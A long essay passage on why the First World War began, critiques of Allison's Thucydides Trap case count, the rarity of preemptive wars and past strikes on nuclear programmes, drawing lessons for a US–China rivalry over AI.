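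Finally, frightened governments cling to their allies. French leaders believed that Germany would attack France next if it beat Russia, so they would not try to restrain Russia by threatening to abandon it. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, later wrote that breaking the alliance would have left France alone and at its rivals' mercy.

Van Evera suggests that if leaders in the summer of 1914 had understood how strong defence was, armies might have mobilised into their own trenches and stayed there, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed within the Balkans. This is a guess, but historians can check the record of each decision that a different belief should have changed.

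### July 1914, day by day

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb student shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. For the next three weeks nobody was racing to mobilise, and the main decisions were about whether to act while conditions were favourable. On 7 July the Austrian war minister argued for fighting at once because the balance of power would move against Austria. The next day the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought Germany could gain from either a war it had a prospect of winning or a diplomatic crisis that split the Entente of France, Russia and Britain. The timing also suited Germany because Austria, its only dependable ally, was certain to fight over a Balkan quarrel but might not have fought over a colonial one.

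Austria sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum on 23 July. Austrian and German leaders hoped to crush Serbia before the other powers could react, and then be conciliatory. This plan denied those powers the chance to warn Germany what would follow.

Russia began secret military preparations on 25 July, sending the orders by telegram from four in the afternoon until nearly half past three the next morning. Berlin received its first reports early on 26 July, and by the afternoon of 27 July German intelligence was sure that Russia was preparing. France also began quiet preparations on 25 July, and the Germans took about two days to notice.

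Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia announced that it would mobilise against Austria alone. Russian generals then told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation and that improvising one would disrupt the timetables for a general mobilisation. They may have exaggerated the difficulty. The generals expected Germany to attack, and a partial mobilisation would have left the border with Germany exposed.

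From 29 July, arguments about losing days or hours dominated the crisis. Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists after Germany had started. Moltke told Bethmann Hollweg that the military situation was worsening daily. Jagow told the Russians that even their partial mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise. Meanwhile, Germany's civilian leaders were realising that Britain would probably fight, and they began looking for a way out of the crisis.

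On 30 July the Russian agriculture minister predicted "certain catastrophe" if the country delayed mobilising. Sazonov, who feared that Germany was already preparing in secret, pressed for general mobilisation, and Russia ordered it at six that evening. He hoped to keep the order quiet, but the next morning red notices calling up reservists appeared in the streets of St Petersburg, and the German ambassador astonished officials by bringing one to the foreign ministry. Berlin had firm confirmation at 11.45 and began its own preliminary mobilisation at one o'clock, less than a day after the Russian order.

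Germany ordered full mobilisation on 1 August, and its troops entered Luxembourg the same day. When the Kaiser asked whether the whole army could go east instead of attacking France, Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions. German troops invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain entered the war.

Van Evera concludes from these events that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive". Leaders thought a lead of one to three days mattered, and he estimates that a government that moved first could gain two to four days. But he has to infer most of the motives, since few of those involved recorded why they acted. Snyder is more sceptical, because all the armies assembled well back from the border so that a surprise attack could not catch them half-ready, and they did not start racing when Austria delivered its ultimatum. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn,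 thought Germany could mobilise two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner.

Germany had also apparently decided to fight when it heard of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. The race to mobilise may therefore have changed the date and manner of the war more than its likelihood. The evidence that windows mattered is stronger, because German and Austrian leaders spoke openly of fighting now to avoid a worse war later.

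### Why armies favoured attack

Snyder traces the offensive doctrines to the armies themselves. A general who attacks can plan his campaign in advance, while a defender has to wait and improvise. Attacking also offers quick, glorious victories with few losses, which bring an army prestige and money, and it leaves diplomats less to do once war begins. Officers train to expect war, so they tend to favour fighting before the enemy grows stronger. Snyder thinks these biases are common to armies but became extreme before 1914 because civilians had stopped supervising the planners or had fallen out with them.

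In Germany, nobody outside the General Staff had a real say over the war plan. When Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor before Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Schlieffen meant to violate Belgian neutrality, he deferred to him at once. The staff also biased its own war games. Games at the turn of the century had shown that a small German force could hold off a French attack. But in 1912, when Austria complained about the lack of German help against Russia, the staff played out a campaign that sent the army east first, giving the French side Belgian and Dutch troops and leaving unrealistically few Germans to face them. The French side broke through before the Germans could win in the east, which seemed to confirm that Germany had to attack France first.

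The French doctrine came out of a domestic quarrel between republican politicians and the officer corps. The army had wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason in the Dreyfus affair, and the scandal left the two sides deeply distrustful of each other. Politicians then cut military service to two years and wanted to rely more on reservists. Both sides agreed that reservists could defend but that only long-serving soldiers could attack, so a doctrine of all-out attack became the army's best argument for longer service. General Michel, the commander-in-chief, proposed using reservists to hold a line along the Belgian border, where the Germans eventually came. Joffre and his allies had him dismissed in 1911, and France restored three-year service in 1913.

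Russia had two plans of attack and nobody to choose between them. General Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany, while General Alekseyev and the regional commanders wanted to attack Austria. Each side had powerful supporters, so Russia prepared for both attacks and gave neither enough troops. *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder's book on the offensive doctrines, explains each country's separately.

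These local reasons complicate the idea of a single cult of the offensive. If each army had its own use for an offensive doctrine, each would also have had its own reason to resist better evidence about machine guns.

### Why the evidence of earlier wars changed so little

Before 1914 there was plenty of evidence that modern firearms favored the defender. Entrenched Boer riflemen in South Africa inflicted heavy losses on the British between 1899 and 1902. Russian and Japanese troops fought over trenches and barbed wire in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905 while European officers watched. The banker Ivan Bloch predicted in 1898 that modern firearms would lead to stalemate, but few general staffs took a civilian's forecast seriously.

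Armies adopted offensive doctrines before 1914 partly because the evidence against them was less clear than it looks now. Japan attacked in Manchuria and won, though with terrible losses. An officer could reasonably conclude that determined infantry could still take trenches if commanders accepted the casualties. British and French officers went further and argued that attacking raised soldiers' morale enough to make up for the defenders' firepower, a claim no peacetime exercise could disprove.

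Others accepted the evidence that defenders were strong but denied that it mattered. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi conceded that defence was the stronger form of fighting, yet insisted that the attacker had a large advantage in war as a whole. Schlieffen saw the strength of defenders in Manchuria and concluded that attackers would have to try harder. German officers also argued that their economy could not survive a long war, and they treated their need for a quick victory as a reason to expect one.

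The French general Ferdinand Foch used flawed arithmetic to argue that better guns favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. But the attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders in both cases, and Foch did not account for his attackers having to walk across open ground towards men in trenches.

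Snyder points out that general staffs also read much the same literature and copied the armies they admired, so agreement among several of them was weaker evidence for the offensive than it seemed. Even some Belgian officers wanted to attack.

### Alliances, mobilisation and a long war

Sagan (1986) argued in *1914 Revisited* that the offensive plans served alliance aims that a purely defensive army could not have met. If most of the German army attacked France, Russia could help France only by invading Germany quickly. Germany could not save Austria from Russia by staying behind its own fortresses. On this view, governments would have planned attacks even if they had fully understood how much machine guns favored defenders.

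Danilov's career is good evidence for Sagan's view. He doubted that the Russian army could match Germany's and proposed a purely defensive plan in 1910. By 1913 he wanted to invade East Prussia anyway, because he feared that France would otherwise fall. Van Evera would answer that states needed their allies so badly only because they thought conquest was easy, and documents probably cannot settle which belief came first. If Sagan is right, persuading the generals that trenches were strong would have done little to prevent the war unless the alliances had also changed.

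Trachtenberg challenges the idea that leaders stumbled into war without understanding their own mobilisation plans. He argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that the men who ordered general mobilisation knew it would very probably mean war. In *New Light on 1914* he adds that the Russians and French misled others about their preparations, which suggests they knew the risk. He also doubts A.J.P. Taylor's phrase "war by timetable", because the continental governments gave very little thought to the terms of a settlement. They moved towards the brink as part of their bargaining, since only the danger of war would make anyone compromise.

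The timing of events casts doubt on Fischer's reading of one of his key quotations. On 30 July Bethmann Hollweg told Prussian ministers that Russia did not want war and that its mobilisation was unlike a western European one. Fischer took this to mean that Germany was using Russia's general mobilisation as a pretext. But Berlin heard the first rumours of the general mobilisation only very late that night, so Bethmann Hollweg was probably talking about the partial mobilisation.

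Trachtenberg also finds preventive thinking in Paris and St Petersburg. Asked on 29 July whether war could be avoided, Poincaré reportedly replied that avoiding it would be a great pity, since France would never find better conditions. The political scientist Dale Copeland objects that France and Russia would have preferred the existing order to war, while Germany preferred a continental war even to a local victory over Serbia. The historian Stephen Schuker adds that Germany had no intelligence suggesting that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis, who introduces their exchange, thinks German fears were not unreasonable.

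Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory*, draws on newer research in German military records to argue that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and knowingly chose it to win dominance in Europe, and so were under no illusion. As early as 1905, Moltke had told the Kaiser that the next war would be a long struggle against a whole nation and that no single battle would decide it. If Lieber is right, the talk of victory in weeks was bravado, or a hope that the planners did not fully share.

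Some evidence counts against Lieber. The Bavarian envoy's report predicting victory in four weeks was a private dispatch, so it was not meant to raise the troops' morale. Germany also did little to prepare its economy for a long war. Moltke may have hoped for a short war but feared a long one.

But Lieber's argument does not remove the danger of windows. As the formula for preventive war showed, a government that is certain war is coming no longer treats the harm from war as a reason to wait. If Moltke believed in 1914 that Germany would otherwise face an equally terrible war in 1917 with worse odds, expecting a terrible war would not have restrained him.

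### Inevitable war and improbable war

In *The Topos of Inevitable War in Germany in the Decade before 1914* (1981), the historian Wolfgang Mommsen described how the idea of a coming war spread from German soldiers and nationalist writers to a wider public, which then limited what the government could do. A topos is a stock theme that people repeat until it seems obvious. Bethmann Hollweg complained in 1909 that nobody could conduct a foreign policy with "these idiots", meaning the Pan-German nationalists. An admiral close to the Kaiser later said that a weak government had given in to public chauvinism in July 1914.

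In February 1914 Russian officers in Kiev reported that public lectures in Germany were getting people used to the idea that war with Russia was inevitable. General Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, later defended the general mobilisation by saying "we knew that war was inevitable" with Germany as well as Austria. German talk of inevitable war thus helped convince Russian officers that they must prepare for one, and their preparations then reinforced the German belief.

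Holger Afflerbach, however, in the collection *An Improbable War?* (2007), found plenty of evidence that many politicians, businessmen and journalists thought a great war unlikely, because it would be so destructive and because diplomats had settled one crisis after another over Morocco and the Balkans. Relations between Britain and Germany were improving, as Chong and Hall also note. According to a HistoryNet essay on the mood of 1914, the young men at Oxford may not have expected war that summer, but they were ready for it.

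Confidence in peace could also be dangerous. A government that thinks a great war improbable may push harder, expecting its opponent to back down.

Mommsen and Afflerbach could both be right, because different people held different beliefs and some probably held both. A German minister could think that war with Russia was certain one day but that Russia would give way this time. He might then support a risky ultimatum to Serbia in July, and see little point in retreating once Russia did not yield. Copeland, in his reply to Trachtenberg, draws a similar distinction between governments, arguing that Germany feared a decline over several years, while France and Russia mobilised because they expected war within days.

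### How far 1914 applies to AI

Historians still disagree about who caused the war in 1914, and so about what it is an example of. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list six views, including Konrad Jarausch's view that Germany took a calculated risk that went wrong. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, writes that the old view that Germany was fully responsible is eroding. The beliefs of 1914 also did not always lead to war. Moltke was already calling for war in December 1912, two months after the First Balkan War broke out, but the great powers stayed at peace. Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, finds the wider European evidence that offensive advantages cause war "decidedly mixed".

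The case is more useful for showing how a belief influences a decision. Germany could estimate roughly when its window of opportunity would close, because anyone could read about the Russian programme and work out when it would finish. Forecasts of when a rival will reach superintelligence could likewise give a government that trusted them a deadline for acting, although they are far less reliable than the estimates for the Russian programme.

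If a government had a secret plan, like Germany's for Liège, to sabotage a rival's data centres at the first sign of a crisis, its own diplomats might not know which of the rival's moves would trigger the attack, and the rival would not know either. Snyder's account is also a reason to ask who benefits from a doctrine. An armed service or an AI company that gains money and influence from the belief that a lead in AI would be decisive is badly placed to judge whether that belief is true.

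Nuclear weapons are the biggest difference between 1914 and today. A German general in 1914 could imagine defeating France and keeping Berlin safe, but no Chinese or American general can expect to conquer the other country without risking the destruction of his own. Chong and Hall report the common view that such an attempt would amount to suicide. They also cite geography, since China has no neighbour that threatens to invade it as Russia seemed to threaten Germany, and China cannot blockade or invade the United States. They find that few people in either country now believe, as many Europeans did in 1914, that nations must fight for survival and that only the fittest can win.

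How reassuring nuclear weapons are depends on which account of 1914 is right. Snyder stresses that defenders had the advantage in 1914, but that this did not keep the peace because governments planned as if defenders did not. Nuclear deterrence might fail in the same way if a leader came to believe that AI could find and destroy an enemy's missiles. But the effects of a nuclear weapon are much harder to deny than those of a machine gun, and no one claims that high morale can overcome them. If Lieber is right, German leaders accepted a war they knew would be dreadful, so understanding the costs does not always prevent war either. However, they did not expect to lose their capital in the first hour, which could happen in a nuclear war.

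The rivalry that mattered most in July 1914 was between Germany and Russia, although people usually compare today's rivalry with the one between Britain and Germany. Graham Allison counts Britain and Germany among his cases of a ruling power and a rising one. But Germany had by then resigned itself to British supremacy at sea, and its leaders greeted a false report of British neutrality with champagne. They feared Russia's growth and expected Germany to decline relative to Russia.

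Chong and Hall worry that comparing China to imperial Germany does harm, because people who expect China to behave the same way will read ordinary disputes as steps towards war. They think the alliances of 1914 offer a more useful lesson for East Asia, where security also depends on a network of bilateral commitments. France feared that a stronger Russia would lose interest in their alliance, so it tied itself more closely to Russia and accepted the risk of a war over the Balkans, where France had little at stake.

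## Comparing many cases: the Thucydides Trap and strikes on nuclear programmes

Historians can trace Moltke's belief in a coming war through the decisions of July 1914, but they cannot learn from one war how often such a belief leads to war. That takes many cases, including some in which frightened leaders held back. Researchers have counted great-power rivalries, wars that began with a first strike, and attacks on nuclear programmes. Those attacks are the closest precedent for a government watching a rival acquire a technology that might prove decisive.

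### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard University, named the Thucydides Trap after the Athenian general who wrote the history of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. Thucydides traced that war to the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017) looks for similar rivalries since 1500. His team lists sixteen in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, twelve of which ended in war.

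| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | War? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No |
| Early 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Yes |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Yes |
| Early 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Yes |
| Mid to late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Yes |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Britain | Yes |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | Yes |
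| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Yes |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Yes |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Yes |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Yes |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Yes |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Yes |
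| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No |
| Since the 1990s | Britain and France | Germany | No |

The team explains its rules in the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*. It started from well-known general histories and noted every case they describe of a major rising power competing with a major ruling one. Where specialists disagreed, it followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. A power can rule a region, as the Habsburgs did in sixteenth-century Europe, or a domain, as Britain later did at sea. A conflict counts as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The team tried to include every case since 1500 rather than a sample, and argues that this avoids the usual selection problems. It concedes that scholars do not agree on how to measure national power.

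Allison denies that war between the United States and China is inevitable, and he reads Thucydides's "inevitable" as an exaggeration. Mandel (2016) shows in *The Thucydides Trap, Updated* that Allison's 2015 article in the *Atlantic* turns from the twelve rivalries that ended in war to the four that stayed peaceful. In the Belfer Center's *Applied History*, a later director of the centre presents the cases as a warning rather than a prediction of what must happen. But Allison also wrote in the *Atlantic* that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not".

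A leader who remembered the number but forgot the qualification would hold a dangerous belief, because three in four is far above the 25 per cent threshold in the starting case of the preventive model. However, Allison's figure is the chance of at least one war over a whole rivalry, and a rivalry can be long. The one between the Habsburgs and the Ottomans lasted more than 170 years. A 75 per cent chance spread evenly over fifty years is less than 3 per cent a year, so the figure is a poor guide to whether the next crisis will end in war.

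### How the 75 per cent moves

Much of the dispute is over which rivalries belong on the list, and the result changes with how terms are defined, which cases are included and how they are grouped. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, complains that Allison never defines "rise", "rule" or "rapid shift". It is unclear, for example, whether a country qualifies if it closes a fifth of the economic gap with its rival in ten years, or in fifty. The project's website lists fourteen more cases under consideration, only seven of which ended in war. Another critique, *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, sorts the original sixteen cases by whether they involved alliances.

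| Cases counted | Wars | Rivalries | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| The Second World War counted once | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Without Germany since the 1990s | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| With the fourteen further cases | 19 | 30 | 63% |
| Only cases since about 1950 | 1 | 7 | 14% |
| Allison's cases with alliances | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Allison's cases without alliances | 3 | 6 | 50% |

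Allison lists the Second World War twice, once for Germany and once for Japan, but merging the two entries makes little difference to the share of cases that ended in war. Hanania also asks why reunified Germany counts as a challenger to Britain and France when all three were allies in NATO. Dropping that case would strengthen Allison's argument, since it is one of the four without a war.

The estimate changes most when only recent cases are counted. One war in seven cases gives a 14 per cent chance of war, which is below the model's threshold of 25 per cent, so a leader who used that figure would wait. If one more of the seven were coded as a war, the chance would double to 29 per cent and the same leader would attack. No government should decide whether to attack based on how a single case is coded.

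Luck could also explain much of the pattern. If every rivalry had an even chance of ending in war, twelve or more wars in sixteen cases would happen about 4 per cent of the time. Nineteen or more in thirty would happen about 10 per cent of the time, which most social scientists would not treat as strong evidence. The gap between cases with and without alliances is no more convincing. If alliances made no difference, at least nine of the twelve wars would fall among the ten cases with alliances about 12 per cent of the time. These calculations also treat the cases as independent, although Germany's defeat in 1918 did much to cause the war of 1939.

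In an appendix to his book, Allison agrees that sixteen cases are too few to support general laws, and says he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not to "create a data set for statisticians". Hanania thinks this is inconsistent with Allison's use of the same cases to tell the public that war is likely and to brief National Security Council staff in 2017.

### Rivals already at odds

Allison's cases are all pairs of states that already threatened each other. Hanania compares this to picking out the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how often they fight, and concluding that any two strong people are likely to fight. Japan's economy grew enormously after 1945, but Japan did not challenge the United States militarily, so Allison's cases don't include it. Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, makes the same point about Japan and West Germany.

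This objection matters more to someone who thinks the rivalry between the United States and China was unavoidable than to someone who already regards them as rivals and only wants to know whether they will fight. Hanania argues that both governments chose the rivalry and could choose differently.

The case file also lacks a comparison group: pairs of similar great powers in which neither was overtaking the other. Without knowing how often such pairs fought, a researcher cannot show that a shift in power makes war more likely. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet Allison's criteria. A team at New York University that re-examined the project also doubts that war is the right outcome to measure, because tension builds long before any fighting, and would rather measure the quality of relations between the two states.

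The political scientist Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) is about these problems of method. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-2* (2020) discusses the book at length, including the disputed assumption that rising powers always want to overturn the existing order and established powers always want to keep it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' essay *Is US War With China Inevitable?* asks why a rising power would not simply wait, since time is on its side, and why a ruling power would defend rules under which it has been declining.

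Allison's own summaries of the twelve wars support these doubts. In seven, the rising power moved first: the Ottomans in Hungary, Sweden in Germany, England against the Dutch, revolutionary France, Germany in 1939, and Japan in both of its cases. The ruling power moved first in only three: France attacked the Habsburgs in 1521 and Prussia in 1870, and Britain and France declared war on Russia in 1854. The war of 1914 and the long series of wars between Britain and France fit neither pattern neatly. Ruling powers therefore attack out of fear of being overtaken less often than the trap's name suggests.

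Leaders of some of the rising powers believed that war was inevitable. The Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus came to believe this about war with the Habsburgs before he landed in Germany in 1630, and he told his parliament that it would be better to fight on enemy soil. Japanese leaders believed the same about war with the United States in 1941.

Britain, by contrast, avoided war with the United States. In January 1896 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned that war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility". He later regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced the United States to a manageable size. Salisbury thus saw his country as declining, thought war was possible and believed that Britain had missed its best chance to act. But the head of the navy thought Britain would certainly lose such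 a war, and Germany was a nearer threat. Britain gave way to American demands over Venezuela, Canada and the Panama Canal.

Changes in conditions over time may be the most important thing the count leaves out. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* finds two facts that support the idea that states fight less when defence is easier. Peace among the major powers has coincided with nuclear weapons, and states that share a border have been much more likely to fight than other states. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and are separated by an ocean, a combination no pair of rivals had before 1945.

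### What Thucydides wrote

Classicists also dispute Allison's reading of the original war. In *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), a review of the book for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Arthur Waldron, a historian of China, argued that the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian had long ago disproved the idea, and complained that the index listed neither. Kagan's *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War* (1969) argues that Athenian power had hardly grown in the years just before the war, and blames leaders who made bad choices when they could have compromised. Badian thought that Thucydides had slanted his account to blame Sparta.

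The word "inevitable" in translations of Thucydides is partly the translator's choice, because the Greek verb he used means to force or compel. Someone can feel compelled to fight even when an outsider thinks he had an alternative.

McKinney (2017), in *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap*, replied that Waldron's review was as superficial as Waldron had called the book. Others accept that Thucydides described a trap but think he described several. An essay in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, lists six, including imperial overstretch, a spiral of violence, and the "victory disease" of leaders whom success has made reckless. These disputes do not change the count, since the war between Athens and Sparta is not among the sixteen cases, but they weaken the impression that Thucydides's work supports it. *Thucydides' Other "Traps"* notes that the phrase has spread anyway, especially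 in China. The political scientist Marco Cesa opens *La trappola di Tucidide è un'illusione* with Xi Jinping's remark in November 2026 that the trap was not destiny.

### East Asian history and powers past their peak

Most of Allison's cases are European. The only East Asian challenger is Japan after 1868, when it was copying European armies and empires. David Kang and Xinru Ma argue in *Power Transitions: Thucydides Didn't Live in East Asia* (2018) that a theory based on Europe, where several states of similar size competed, may not hold for East Asia, which China dominated for centuries. Chinese dynasties fell more often to internal rebellion and decay than to a rising foreign rival. In earlier work, Kang counted only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841.

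That low count also depends on excluding China's repeated fighting with the nomads on its northern frontier and the Manchu conquest. The Manchus, a rising power from beyond the Great Wall, took the country in 1644 after a rebel army had already brought down the Ming dynasty. The old order also relied on China's neighbours accepting its higher rank, which the United States does not. The East Asian record gives good reason to doubt that power transitions lead to war everywhere, but it is a weak basis for predicting peace now.

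Michael Beckley accepts that shifts in power are dangerous but thinks Allison misidentifies the source of the danger. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he examines great powers that grew quickly for years and then slowed sharply. These states tended to crack down at home and expand abroad, using pressure or force to secure the markets and raw materials they had once expected growth to bring. He and Hal Brands argued in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China had reached this point and would be most dangerous in the 2020s.

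If Beckley is right, the risk of war may depend on whether Chinese leaders think their own window of opportunity is closing. A Chinese government that expected to fall behind in AI as well would have one more reason to act soon, while one that expected AI to restore its growth would have a reason to wait. A weakness of Beckley's approach is that historians identify peaks with hindsight. Germany's economy was still growing strongly in 1914, and its generals feared how strong Russia was forecast to become.

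### Belief in a quick victory

In *The Real Thucydides Trap* (2026), an April essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Joshua Rovner draws on Thucydides but rejects the power-transition explanation of the Peloponnesian War. He argues that Athens and Sparta had settled into a stable balance in the decade before the war. Athens had more than 300 triremes, fast warships that rammed enemy ships, and Sparta had an army perhaps six times as large as Athens's. Each side understood the other's strength but thought it could win quickly without confronting that strength.

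The Athenians planned to stay behind their walls and raid the Spartan coast, probably hoping to set off a revolt among Sparta's slaves. They had money for three years of fighting. The Spartans hoped to draw the Athenians into a land battle and to borrow the Persian navy. The slaves did not revolt when Athens needed them to, the Athenian army stayed inside, and Persia was not interested. The war lasted 27 years and left Sparta, the victor, too weak to hold off its other enemies.

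Rovner sees the same mistake forming today. China is the strongest land power in East Asia and the United States the strongest at sea, so neither has an obvious way to defeat the other's main forces. But Chinese planners hope to cut American communications by attacking satellites and networks, and then hit American bases with missiles. American planners hope to destroy Chinese command posts in the first hours. AI strengthens both hopes because it could sort intelligence and choose targets faster. Rovner made an early version of this argument, with little about AI, in 2017 for SMU, his university at the time.

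His recent evidence is the 2026 American war with Iran, a far weaker opponent than China. American aircraft controlled the skies from the start and bombed more than 13,000 targets, yet after weeks of attacks the Iranian government had not given in.

Such overconfidence matters in the preventive model. If generals persuade the government in the starting case that a fast campaign would halve the cost of war, from 0.2 to 0.1, the threshold falls from 25 per cent to zero. A shared belief that the first volley decides the war also raises the first-strike advantage in Schelling's model. Rovner worries that Chinese leaders who hear American officials boast about their technology might conclude that their only hope in a crisis is to shoot first.

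He therefore wants officials to boast less and junior officers from the two countries to meet more often. He also favours some covert sabotage, short of highly destructive attacks, because planners who cannot trust their own equipment may lose faith in complicated plans. But a government that found the sabotage during a crisis could mistake it for the start of an attack.

Some statistical evidence supports the idea that attackers are overconfident. Lindley and Schildkraut, researchers at the University of Notre Dame, looked at 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991 and found that the side that started the war won 55 per cent of them. The figure is 43 per cent for the 47 wars since 1900 and 33 per cent for the 23 since 1945. They treat a defeat as a sign that the attacker miscalculated, but a government may knowingly accept poor odds if it expects an even worse future otherwise.

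### How rare preemptive wars are

*Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, is the standard count of preemptive wars. Reiter found only three wars in which the attacker struck mainly because it feared an imminent attack. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, lists them as the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Three is less than 4 per cent of the 79 major wars that Lindley counts between 1816 and 1997.

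Reiter's explanation is partly political, since a state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its friends. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. She refused to strike first because she expected to need American help, and Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days of the war.

Van Evera's list is longer, with some seven wars since 1740. Some scholars doubt that even 1967 qualifies, arguing that Israel did not face the combination of high alert, vulnerable weapons and equal offensive strength that a truly preemptive war requires. Snyder's doubts about a race to mobilise raise a similar question about 1914. Depending on the definition, the list could shrink to one war or grow several times longer, but preemption does not explain most wars on any count.

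Preventive motives seem much more common. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimates that 29 per cent of major wars between states were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent. He counts a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His data cannot separate the two because they do not record how imminent the threat was. The attackers in these wars had less than half the power of their targets, which suggests they were desperate.

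Lindley's rule misses some cases and probably includes others wrongly. It would leave out Japan's attack in 1941, although Japan feared decline as well as wanting to change the existing order. The Carnegie Council essay goes to the other extreme, calling preventive wars common because most states that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are preventing something.

Reiter's finding is encouraging for a US–China crisis, but it has two limits. First, like Van Evera's count, his leaves out crises that ended peacefully. Second, preemptive wars are probably rare partly because governments that feared surprise attack spent heavily on submarines, hardened silos and warning systems. If AI made such forces easier to find, the record would be less reassuring.

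### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

During the American nuclear monopoly, many Americans expected the Soviet Union to be far more dangerous once it had the bomb. Some wanted to attack first. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for the country to consider starting a war to secure peace. The Air Force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

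Neither man spoke for the government. *Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that preventive war "never got a serious hearing", and that the most important reason was Americans' moral aversion to starting wars. There were also practical reasons. The United States had only about thirteen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning western Europe. American intelligence also misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949, so a strike planned for shortly before the expected date would have been too late.

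The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from American documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy regarded a nuclear-armed China as a grave danger. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied bombing, sabotage and raids by troops from Taiwan.

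In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power much less than others feared, and he warned that American intelligence might not know where all the facilities were and that China could rebuild within a few years. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack at that time, preferring to let China test a bomb, which it did on 16 October.

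A third case came in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Americans objected, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

These are the cases most like a contest over AI between great powers, and all three ended without a strike. Washington held back in 1964 because officials doubted that bombing would achieve much and did not want a wider war. Fear of Chinese retaliation was not the reason, since China could not have hit American territory. Robert Johnson's modest forecast also lowered the government's estimate of what it would lose by waiting. The forecast proved correct, as China did not use its new weapons to dominate Asia.

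### Osirak, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was about to load the reactor with fuel, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over the city. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, also faced an election in three weeks and feared that his opponents would not attack if they won. The threat was years away, but he thought the opportunity to remove it would close within days or weeks.

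Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, disputes the common view that the raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb and so proves that preventive strikes work. She found that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that Iraq's work towards a bomb had been drifting. After the attack, Saddam Hussein gave far more money and people to a secret programme, which turned to enriching uranium at hidden sites. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended that programme.

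In 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs of a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. President Bush declined to bomb it because his intelligence agencies, though sure it was a reactor, had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel destroyed it on 6 September. The Israeli government kept quiet about the strike for more than ten years so that Syria's president could ignore it without looking weak. Syria did not retaliate. The two governments saw the same evidence but drew different conclusions, largely because Israel thought it had more to lose by being wrong.

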